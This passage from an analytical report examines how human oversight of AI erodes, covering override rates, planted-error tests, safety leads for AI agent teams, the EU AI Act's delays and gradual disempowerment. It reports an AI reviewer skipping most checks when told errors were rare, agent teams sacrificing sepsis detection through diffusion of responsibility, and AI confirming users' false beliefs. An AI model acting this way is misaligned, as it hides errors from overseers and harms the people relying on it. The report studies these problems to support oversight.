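The most encouraging evidence comes from offshore oil and gas. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) used a survey of 2,188 people at one company to measure safety climate, meaning employees' shared view of how their workplace handles safety. Among 28 installations, those with worse scores had more leaks over the next 12 months, and the survey explained more of the variation than technical indicators did. However, they had also had more leaks in the previous 12 months, so the scores may reflect staff's knowledge that their installation leaks every year. Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues found "some support" for safety climate as a predictor in 49,500 survey responses collected between 2001 and 2015.

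Results from a similar survey can mean something different in another organization. Payne and colleagues surveyed 748 people at an oil and gas company in the Middle East in 2018 and compared the answers with 12 years of event records. General safety climate had no significant relationship with recorded events. Scores on questions specific to process safety did, but they were better in departments that had recorded more events in 2010, 2011 and 2013. Payne and colleagues interpret this as a sign that those departments had since improved.

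Broader reviews are no more conclusive. Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes*, judged that 27 of 48 studies gave evidence of a link between leading indicators and later outcomes such as injuries. All 48 were observational, and over 80 per cent had a moderate or high risk of bias. A review of 174 documents for Norway's petroleum regulator, summarized in JPT's *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries*, found a lack of documented relationships between indicators and the risk of a major accident. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019), in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, write that nobody has demonstrated the expected logical connection between leading and lagging indicators.

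A good score on a leading indicator is not known to mean a lower risk of disaster, and this would be hard to prove because disasters are rare. In human review of AI, though, simple arithmetic shows, without a survey of past accidents, that if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors and the AI makes as many as before, more errors must escape.

### Seven measures for work that relies on AI

An AI-dependent organization could track the following:

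| Measure | What it measures | How it misleads | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or correct | Falls if the AI improves or if reviewers stop looking | Reject trivial faults to seem diligent |
| Time per review | How long an output is open before a decision | Skilled reviewers are faster, and an open window may go unread | Leave the window open |
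| Share approved unedited | How often AI text goes out unchanged | Good drafts need no changes | Change one word in each |
| Number and age of exceptions | Waivers of the usual checks, and how long they have lasted | Falls when an exception becomes the rule | Close an old exception and open an identical one |
| Independent re-checks | Faults a second reviewer finds in approved outputs | The second reviewer may have the same blind spots | Choose easy cases |
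| Time to restore work without the AI | How long an outage would stop the work | A test on a quiet day looks too good | Warn staff beforehand |
| Staff able to do the task unaided | Remaining human skill | A few skilled people may not be able to handle the volume | Set an easy test, or coach people just before it |

Software can log the first three, so organizations will probably favour them, but they are the hardest to interpret. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in hospital pilots needed to edit nearly every AI-drafted reply to patients before sending it. Researchers often measure this editing by edit distance, which is how much the final text differs from the draft. If half the drafts later went out unedited, the hospital could not tell from that alone whether the drafts had improved or the clinicians were checking them less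 carefully.

How long an exception has been open can matter more than how many are open. At NASA, a manager waived the same launch constraint before each flight after July 1985. A monthly count would have stayed at one open exception, even as its growing age showed that a temporary permission was becoming permanent.

For re-checks, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers take random samples of AI-generated research work and record what kind of human review each output had, how much AI helped with the review, what defects people found and how long that took. Last month's work will nearly always look cleaner than last year's because its defects have had less time to surface, so a fair comparison counts only defects found within, say, 90 days of approval.

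The last two measures show whether the organization could cope without the AI. Suppose 2,000 claims arrive daily and ten employees can still process claims by hand, at 40 a day each. They could handle a fifth of the work, and the backlog would grow by 1,600 claims a day until the AI came back. A manager who knew only how many employees were trained might overestimate how well prepared the organization was.

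### What a falling override rate means

An override rate that falls from 4 to 2 per cent can mean either that the AI has improved or that reviewers have got worse. The consequences for escaped errors are very different, as this example shows for reviewers who override only faulty outputs:

| | Before | Now, if the AI improved | Now, if reviewers got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
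| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Override rate | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Escaped errors | 1% | 0.5% | 3% |

Suppose reviewers used to catch 80 per cent of an AI's errors and now find half as many errors in the same volume of work. If the AI has improved and the reviewers are as good as before, the number of errors that escape review has halved. If the AI is unchanged and the reviewers have got worse, that number has tripled. To find out which has happened, someone can put outputs with known faults into the reviewers' normal queue, count how many they catch, and withdraw the rest before they take effect. A catch rate near 80 per cent would mean that the AI had improved, and one near 40 per cent would mean that the reviewers had got worse.

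A small test gives only a rough estimate of reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 74 of 100 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 65 to 82 per cent. With an override rate of 3 per cent, that range means escaped errors could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.6 per cent of outputs.

To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate (the share of planted errors that reviewers find) from 90 to 80 per cent, an organization needs about 200 planted errors in each period. With 50 in each period, it would miss a fall of that size about seven times in ten. Detecting the same fall by re-checking approved work would take far more checks. If 10 per cent of outputs are faulty, escaped errors would rise from 1 to 2 per cent of all outputs, and the organization would need more than 2,000 re-checks in each period to detect the rise.

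### Planted images in airport baggage

Airport security has used planted errors for over two decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing X-ray machines that occasionally insert a fictional gun or other threat into the image of a passenger's bag. The machines record whether the screener notices it. Officials hoped this would measure screeners' performance and make them more diligent.

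In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50 per cent better odds of finding the item in a covert test. This is good evidence that performance on planted errors reflects a real ability.

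The scores overstated how well screeners detected smuggled items, though. Screeners found 79 per cent of those items but a larger share of the planted images. In earlier research at an international airport, screeners had judged about a third of such images unrealistic. An office that plants obvious errors in AI drafts would similarly overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones.

Average scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the planted images. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of the images each year, so many could have been several years old. As scores approached the maximum, it became harder to distinguish good screeners from weaker ones. Reaching a basic standard of reliability required 93 planted images per screener at first and 189 by the final half-year. Buser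 and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score nears 90 per cent.

The airport planted a threat in 2.9 per cent of bags. At that rate, an organization would need about 6,900 reviews to include 200 planted errors. A large claims department could do this in days, whereas a small legal team might take years. The team could plant errors more often, but its reviewers would then see far more faults than usual and would probably pay closer attention, which would raise the catch rate the team was trying to measure.

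### Planted errors in AI review

*EduPanel* (2026) ran a similar test on the review of AI outputs, planting errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asking human experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors overall, but 29 per cent of those that were 2 points off and 55 per cent of those that were 4 points off, so a catch rate means little without a description of the errors.

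The experts also objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. If 5 per cent of outputs were faulty, reviewers like these would override about 12 per cent of all outputs, and four out of five overrides would be of sound work. If their false alarm rate then dropped to 4 per cent, the override rate would halve even though they missed no more errors than before. Organizations therefore need to include some outputs that they know to be correct. Some baggage systems do the equivalent by showing complete images of harmless bags.

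Other trials have tested AI as the reviewer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93 because they missed different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Testers who plant only wrong statements would not detect this weakness, which is particularly serious for anyone who relies on AI summaries. Litvak did not count false alarms, so it is unclear how many groundless objections a person would have to read to find the 93 real errors.

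Telling an AI reviewer that errors are rare can make it skip most of its checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts that sometimes contained a wrong financial figure, and it could look up the true figures. When the researchers told it that 2 per cent of drafts were faulty, it checked nothing in three cases out of four. With nine look-ups it caught every planted error, so its catch rate depended on whether it looked up the figures. The paper cautions that this shows nothing directly about people.

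None of these three trials followed human reviewers over months of ordinary work, which would be necessary to detect drift in their catch rate.

### When the score becomes the goal

An indicator becomes less informative once people have a reason to improve the number itself. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, says in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (CCPS, 2022) that an indicator should be open to audit and free from pressure to produce a particular result. Few workplaces can guarantee freedom from that pressure. The European Union requires extra training for baggage screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores. Both practices give screeners a reason to memorize the planted images. Office reviewers under similar pressure could reject more work, which would raise their catch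 rate but delay good work.

Managers may have more to gain from cheating than reviewers do, since whoever chooses the planted errors can pick easy ones. A trend can also improve when nobody cheats. In 2021, CCPS and the American Petroleum Institute moved leaks of acids and other corrosives to lower categories because they had tended to do less harm than toxic or flammable leaks. CCPS acknowledges that this may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount that leaks. An AI-dependent organization that reclassifies some faults as "minor" needs to recalculate its old figures the same way, or it will appear to have improved.

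### Where the boundary is

These indicators can show that an organization's safety margin is shrinking, but not how close it is to losing control. A catch rate of 80 per cent may be ample for film recommendations but disastrous for drug doses, because the danger also depends on how often the AI errs, how much harm an error does and what other checks exist. Rasmussen thought the most promising way to manage risk was to identify the boundary of safe operation and make it visible to the people working near it. Engineers can identify that boundary for a pressure vessel by calculating when it will burst, but nobody has a comparable figure for an insurer or a hospital that relies on AI.

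The boundary can also move while every indicator stays the same. A supplier's update may introduce a new kind of error, which planted errors may not test for because they are usually modelled on known ones. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) considers it vital to track leading metrics but accepts that they are "not predictive of the future".

Rare failures that affect many organizations at once are harder still to anticipate. Suppose 1,000 organizations use the same AI model for five years without a serious failure. If their risks were independent, they would have 5,000 years of experience between them, and the upper bound on each one's annual risk would be 0.06 per cent. But if the main danger is a flaw in the model that would affect them all in the same year, they have only five years of experience, and the upper bound is 45 per cent. An organization cannot tell from its own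 indicators which figure applies, because that depends on what the other 999 are using.

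## Countermeasures and the evidence for them

A warning that the safety margin is shrinking helps only if someone has the power to act on it. Most remedies that researchers and investigators propose for drift give someone that power or make warnings harder to overlook. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies in working organizations, and they can also weaken over time.

### Authority to stop the work

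From July 1985, the manager of NASA's booster project waived the launch constraint on the project's own boosters before every flight. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted in Warwick). The board (2003) recommended making an independent engineering authority responsible for all technical requirements and every waiver of them.

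Congressional staff asked David Woods, a safety researcher who had advised the board, how to design a safety organization that would work. *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) describes a trap he calls "cold water and an empty gun". Safety staff who question a decision pour cold water on production, but when managers ask what to do instead, the staff have nothing to offer. Managers then start leaving them out of decisions.

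Woods proposes four requirements for safety staff. They should be independent, with their own funding and leaders who answer to someone outside the normal chain of command. They should be involved in everyday decisions, such as granting waivers and defining what counts as an anomaly. They should also be informed about how people really work, and informative about where the organization should spend money to become safer. He admits that these requirements conflict. Staff who join in daily decisions may come to share the assumptions they are there to question, while those who keep their distance can end up counting things that don't matter.

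Woods supports this design mostly by analogy with Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries and irrigation, where several overlapping authorities often manage a shared resource better than a single one does. The analogy is imperfect because fishers can see their catch shrinking, whereas a shrinking safety margin is hard to see. Woods also expects safety staff to lose influence as memories of the last failure fade, so he wants their budget kept separate, although the leaders who grant that budget can still cut it.

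Rasmussen thought that once regulators set goals instead of detailed rules, safety would become one criterion in every ordinary decision and the separate safety organization would be obsolete. But in his own model, the people making those decisions are under pressure to save money and effort, which counts against this view. An AI-dependent organization could make careful review part of everyone's job and still let someone with no delivery target decide on exceptions.

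### A safety lead for teams of AI agents

Researchers can rerun a team of AI agents dozens of times under different organizational structures, which they cannot do with an organization like NASA. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

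A single agent usually chose more safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix harm they found outside their own part. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

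They then tried various changes to the team. This table gives the results for the sepsis task across five models:

| Arrangement | Gain in share of cases caught, compared with the plain team | Share of the gain explained by more testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 6% |
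| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close it either. The document seems to have worked differently from the lead, by making the agents more cautious in general.

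Combining the lead and the document also worked most reliably on a second task, recommending news articles, although it only partly closed the gap for one model. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead from outside the chain of delegation raised the Claude Opus 4.1 team's ethics score, as judged by an AI model, above the single agent's.

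These results support giving one agent both responsibility and authority, which is close to what the Columbia board wanted for people. But every agent was a Claude model, and the extra safety meant worse results on the business goal. Each team also built only one product, so no safety lead had to keep objecting through years of success, and the experiment can't show whether the arrangement resists drift.

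### Visible boundaries instead of wider margins

Rasmussen doubted that wider margins or safety campaigns would last, because people use up the extra margin and campaigns need constant effort. A wider margin can leave people less safe if the new design fails more suddenly or leaves less room to recover. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. He thought working close to a known boundary might be safer than relying on a wide margin that wears away unpredictably.

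A company can widen its safety margin by having two people read every AI output, but each reader may soon start relying on the other. To make the boundary of acceptable performance visible, the company could show reviewers what share of planted errors they catch, next to the lowest share it accepts. It could also decide beforehand what to do if reviewers fall below that minimum, such as taking the AI off that kind of work until their catch rate recovers.

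Rasmussen's argument is persuasive, but he had no trial to support it. Most organizations would have to choose the limit themselves, and could loosen it in quiet periods, as Cook and Rasmussen warned. Displaying the original limit beside the current one would at least make the change visible.

### Exceptions, new versions and the burden of proof

An expiry date on an exception to a rule keeps people from forgetting about it, because someone has to decide again whether to allow it. Expiry alone is not enough, however, since NASA's project manager had to make that decision before each flight and always granted the waiver. Renewal works as a check only if the person granting it does not benefit from it and has to see new evidence. A limit on the number of renewals would also help, because the organization would eventually have to fix the problem or openly change the rule.

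Barkett and colleagues recommend that each new generation of models be shown to be safe on its own evidence, regardless of how earlier ones performed. Organizations that use AI could do the same for every version they adopt. At $5 a review, 1,000 reviews of each monthly version would cost $60,000 a year. If all 1,000 reviews of a version found no fault, the upper bound on its fault rate would be about 0.3 per cent. Rerunning a stored set of cases with known answers is cheaper but can miss new kinds of fault, as Anthropic's own tests did with Claude Code. Testing each version afresh is likely to become less thorough over time, because people will suggest shorter tests after many versions have passed.

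Barkett and colleagues also want the burden of proof to fall on those who want to proceed. A developer would release a model in stages, moving to the next stage only with positive evidence of safety, and the people who could halt the release would be independent of those who wanted to ship it. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite burden, because they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

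False alarms can undermine a rule that staff must stop work when an alert goes off. If a team has to stop for 200 alerts a year and only two are real, its staff will be tempted to accept weaker and weaker proof that an alert is false, until they are pasting a standard sentence into a form. OpenAI's rule, which gives staff 30 minutes to prove a serious alert false, could easily decay in this way. Someone could check for this by rereading a sample of the justifications a month later, without the time pressure.

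The study of high-reliability organizations offers a less formal remedy. Roberto describes research into why some organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, remain nearly free of errors despite extreme hazards. People in these organizations treat small errors as possible signs of a larger problem, and in an emergency they defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. Woods describes a similar habit among skilled weather forecasters, who arrive at work looking for the day's most uncertain problem, while less skilled ones wait for events.

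These are sensible habits, but researchers chose these organizations because they had succeeded, which is the opposite of the selection bias in evidence from accidents. Other organizations with the same habits may have had disasters, and some careless ones have clean records through luck.

### Raw records and protected dissent

Safety staff who can access the original records do not have to depend on summaries, and AI search now makes those records practical to use. Woods warns that a place in senior management does not replace this access, because it can leave safety staff out of touch with daily work. Staff may also stop opening the records even though they still have access. Logging how often they open them would make this visible.

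Records leave out much of what matters, so organizations also need people to be willing to speak. Some evidence suggests that protecting people who report problems makes a large difference. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* cites the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Reports of near-collisions tripled when the FAA gave pilots immunity from prosecution for reporting them, then fell sixfold when it withdrew the immunity. If the fall was from the tripled level, pilots ended up reporting half as much as before the offer, so offering protection and later withdrawing it may do more harm than never offering it. However, some of the additional reports may have been trivial, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the FAA got better information.

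Protecting people who raise objections does not ensure that anyone listens to them. Leon Ray's memos about the booster joint apparently went unanswered. Barkett and colleagues recommend that organizations record each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it upwards, bypassing the managers under pressure to ship. Ray would then have received an answer, though perhaps only a polite refusal. The procedure would also have done little about Columbia's foam, since few people had objected to it.

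### Regular work without the AI

To maintain its staff's skills, an organization can have them do some of the work without AI. Suppose an insurer with 2,000 claims a day sets aside 5 per cent for people to process unaided. If each person processes 40 claims a day, this takes two and a half full-time employees. The insurer also gets 100 answers a day that the AI did not influence. Comparing these independent labels with the AI's answers to the same claims helps to detect model drift.

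The colonoscopy studies suggest that skill can decline where doctors routinely use AI, but their results conflict, and none tested whether regular unaided work prevents a decline. Nobody knows whether 5 per cent is enough. Unaided work is also an obvious target for savings because it visibly slows the work, and managers will want to suspend it during busy periods.

Managers also need practice. The Columbia board recommended exercises in which the team running a mission would face possible threats to the crew or the shuttle, with many unknowns, according to Spaceflight Now. An organization that depends on AI could similarly rehearse a day when its main model is unavailable or, worse, produces subtly wrong output.

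### Replacing tired approvers with automated checks

When people approve nearly everything, another remedy is to replace routine human approval with an automated classifier. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than the human testers did. A classifier also doesn't get tired, and it frees people to examine plans and unusual cases.

Organizations may use up this improvement by giving their agents more work, as Rasmussen would expect. Out of 100 dangerous commands, users like those testers would let through about 86 and the classifier about 11. If an organization then gives its agents eight times as much work, about as many dangerous commands will get through as before. The organization also comes to depend on the classifier's supplier, which may be the same company that supplies the agent. An update to either product could change the miss rate, and by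 then few of the organization's employees may remember how to judge a command.

A backup can also hide a fault. Marais and Leveson describe an Air Force system with two relief valves, the second a backup for the first. An operator pressed the button to open the first valve. It stayed shut, but the indicator lights showed it as open because power had reached it. The operator therefore saw no need to open the second valve, and the system exploded. Engineers had not examined the wiring because they trusted the backup. A log entry showing that an automated check approved an action can mislead in the same way, because the check may have approved an unsafe action.

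Automated checks are still the better choice where people have already stopped reading the actions they approve. But someone should keep testing the checks with planted dangerous actions, particularly after updates, and the organization should keep a few people who can judge such actions without help.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on human oversight of AI. Under Article 14, providers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and stop them if necessary. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

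These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without rewriting either article. The main dates for deployers are now:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency, such as disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight and monitoring of high-risk AI in hiring, education, credit, policing or critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
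| Oversight and monitoring of high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

National Law Review warns organizations not to treat the delay as a broad pause, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the existing bans on certain practices still apply. But as of December 2026, the Act does not yet require a bank or an employer to put a competent person in charge of overseeing a high-risk system. It also no longer requires organizations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any particular level.

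The EU's delay of its high-risk AI duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun. Like several revisions of AI developers' safety policies, it loosened a rule just as the rule was about to become a constraint. Outsiders can check the EU's reason more easily than the developers' reasons, because technical standards and national authorities were late, and the law sets fixed new dates. A second postponement for the same reason would look more like drift.

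Even in full force, the Act would leave gaps. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, so an organization could appoint trained people, keep every log and still have reviewers who approve everything. Most systems already on the market before the new dates will also stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a company could let its review of an old system loosen for years without coming under the oversight duty. Older obligations can fill part of this gap. For example, when lawyers filed invented citations, courts enforced their ordinary duty to check.

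### NASA reformed and still lost Columbia

The shuttle's history is the best argument against all these remedies. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, moved control of the shuttle programme to its Washington headquarters and created a central safety office. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) found that just before the Columbia accident, schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected damage "had returned". The programme had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA had handed some safety oversight to contractors. In September 2001 a senior official told Congress that the shuttle's risk had fallen more than fivefold, and that five-minute launch windows, which NASA would not have attempted ten years earlier, were "now becoming routine".

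NASA never fully tried the remedy, since the new safety office lacked the authority it was meant to have. That offers little reassurance, because other organizations will probably also adopt the parts of a reform that take the least power from managers.

Too few shuttles were lost to show whether the reforms helped. NASA lost one in its first 25 flights and one in the next 88, but if the risk had been the same throughout, there would still have been about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the two losses fell in the first 25. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without a loss, but even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there was an 80 per cent chance of that. NASA's response to a new warning is better evidence. When a large piece of foam came off during the first of those missions, in July 2005, NASA grounded the fleet again for about a year.

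Adding rules does not always prevent failures. Marais and Leveson describe a plant whose managers respond to equipment breakdowns by writing more detailed maintenance procedures and checking more closely that staff follow them. Workers feel distrusted, so some leave and others follow the procedures even when the procedures are wrong. Breakdowns continue, so managers write still more procedures. Barkett and colleagues agree that new rules alone are unlikely to be enough.

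This is a good reason to have few countermeasures and to test each one. A safety office that has stopped nothing for three years may have had nothing to stop, or its staff may have learned not to try. An organization could find out by occasionally sending the office a request for an exception that the office should refuse, just as it plants errors for its reviewers. If the office approves the request, the organization learns that its staff have stopped objecting before an accident happens.

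## Does drift explain gradual disempowerment?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that a society might one day be unable to refuse what its AI systems recommend, after many small transfers of work to AI that each seemed sensible. A company can test its safety office by sending it a request it ought to refuse, but it is harder to test whether a whole society could still refuse.

### The argument, premise by premise

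Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast this process with the sudden AI takeover that most writers on the subject have in mind. Their argument has six premises:

1. People steer economies, cultures and states openly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. These systems also serve people because they depend on them. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks.
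3. AI that can do the same work removes this dependence.
4. Competition rewards organizations that replace people, so those that hold back lose ground.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in the others. Economic power influences culture and politics, and cultural change alters what people buy and vote for.
6. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI to seek power. It would be enough for AI to pursue the existing goals of firms and governments, such as profit or security, more effectively and with less need for people's cooperation.

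The second premise is plausible but hard to assess. A government that depends on workers' taxes has good reason to keep workers healthy and educated. But many governments also support pensioners, whose labour they don't need. Pensioners and their working relatives vote, so this example shows that some people can keep some influence without working, but not that a whole population could.

The sixth premise needs separate evidence because a severe loss of influence can still be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Both conditions could hold while people keep their formal authority.

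### What carries over from drift

The steps toward gradual disempowerment are small, and each makes sense to the organization taking it. A hospital adopts a better diagnostic tool, and a firm automates its accounts because its rival has. Barkett and colleagues write that normalization of deviance "does not require villains", and gradual disempowerment likewise doesn't require anyone to intend it.

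Overseers also tend to drift along with the people they oversee. An auditor examining a million AI decisions will probably use AI to do it, and a legislator may ask AI what the audit means. Something similar happened at Alaska Airlines, where the regulator agreed to the longer intervals between wear checks.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a version of this process for one person. An AI that can only give advice gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. A developer might check before launch that no single answer can do much harm, but an answer can do more harm as the user comes to trust the AI. The paper's model is formal, so it shows how influence could grow but not how often it does.

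### Where the comparison breaks down

Vaughan could compare NASA's practice with a design that allowed no erosion, but nobody has written a similar specification for human control of society. The economist Tyler Cowen asks in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Even a large majority of voters in a democracy can't quickly close a company's data centre, because courts and procedures protect the company.

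Cowen's question counts against the idea that people are losing full control, since they never had it. It is a weaker objection to the view that institutions could become less responsive to people than they are now. There are also partial standards for judging current practice. For example, if a statute requires an official to decide a claim, anyone can check whether an official does.

A society might also never have a crash that reveals where the boundary of acceptable performance lies. People who were losing influence might notice only cheaper goods and faster public services. They would also disagree about where the boundary was, since the same change can feel like a loss of control to one person and freedom from paperwork to another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that any measure of influence involves value judgements about which kinds matter and whose interests count.

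Finally, some people may gain from gradual disempowerment. A company that sells AI to governments, or a president who no longer needs the cooperation of thousands of officials, could benefit for as long as other people's influence stayed low. By contrast, nobody at NASA benefited from losing Columbia, so everyone there had a reason to fix the problem once they understood it. Drift models explain mistakes, so they are little help in explaining an outcome that would not be a mistake for the people who benefit.

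### A ministry hands over its work

Imagine a ministry that decides 10,000 benefit claims a week. An official can decide 25 a week without AI, so the ministry employs 400.

The ministry first has AI draft the decisions, which officials check and sign. Each official can now handle 50 claims a week, and the ministry lets its staff shrink to 200 as people retire. Next it gives triage to AI, which approves the 80 per cent of claims that look straightforward and passes the rest to officials. Fifty officials are enough for those. Finally the ministry gives appeals to AI. Since claimants can now have a decision reconsidered within a day, it seems safe to let AI decide the difficult claims too, and the ministry keeps ten officials to monitor the system. Waiting times and costs fall at every step.

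Now suppose the ministry has to switch the AI off overnight. Assume that each experienced official can train four newcomers a year and still decide 25 claims a week, which is generous:

| AI's work so far | Officials left | Time to get back to 400 | Backlog by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 200 | 1 year | 260,000 claims |
| Drafting and triage | 50 | 2 years | 650,000 claims |
| Drafting, triage and appeals | 10 | 3 years | 1,157,000 claims |

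After the first step, switching off the AI would be painful but possible. After the second step, triage, switching it off would leave about 455,000 people waiting for a decision by the end of the first year, and few ministers would keep their jobs after that. At the second step, the ministry has therefore lost its ability to stop using the AI quickly, even though officials still decide every difficult claim.

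A planned return to human decisions would be much easier. The ministry could keep the AI running while it trained people, and the main cost would be their wages. A shortage of trained staff slows reversal but doesn't prevent it, as long as someone knows that reversal is necessary.

The third step removes that knowledge by having a second AI hear appeals instead of officials. The officials' rulings were an independent record of the first AI's mistakes, but the second AI may miss the same mistakes. A fall in successful appeals would then be as hard to interpret as a fall in the override rate.

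*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends two measurements that would have warned the ministry. One is the human share of "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement settles a matter. At the ministry, every claim at first needed an official's agreement, then only a fifth of claims did, and finally none. The other is whether the organization could restore human decision-making, which the ministry could have tested before triage by working for a week without AI.

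The first measurement has a weakness, because an official who signs every draft unread still counts as part of the coalition. The ministry would also need officials to hear a random sample of appeals and some rejected claims that nobody appealed.

Even after the third step, the ministry has not permanently disempowered anyone. Parliament could order it to change course, and it could borrow trained officials from other ministries. A court could rule against it, as an Australian court did with Robodebt. These remedies stop working only if parliament, the courts and the other ministries have made similar changes. Whether disempowerment becomes irreversible across a society therefore depends more on how many institutions change this much at once than on how much any one of them changes.

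*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an extreme version of this, in which institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. People then lose the ability to contest decisions, and delegating more decisions looks even more sensible. The scenario is speculative, but the ministry example shows how the process could be interrupted. Regular human appeals would keep some people practised at making judgements and would produce evidence against further delegation when the AI was wrong.

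### What 1.5 million conversations show

The largest empirical study so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

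A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when the AI confirms a user's delusion of being under surveillance, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe potential for handing over moral judgements, or for handing over personal decisions, was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000.

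Signs of actual harm were less common. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent messages that the AI drafted and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. An average across all conversations would therefore understate the risk in subjects such as relationships.

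Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in subjects can't explain all of the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, for example, fewer users will leave a rating to complain about one, and worrying conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

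Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. A company that relied on ratings would therefore get no warning, and might train its models to have more of these conversations. In a separate test on 360 invented prompts, a standard model of human preferences neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

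The evidence for drift within conversations is mixed. Most conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs escalated, with the user building on each confirmation, but those in which users handed over moral judgements or decisions were usually stable. The study does not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so it can't show whether people defer more over months.

The rates are also approximate. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but severe cases are so rare that even a few errors could distort their rate. If the model wrongly rated 0.05 per cent of harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent rated severe.

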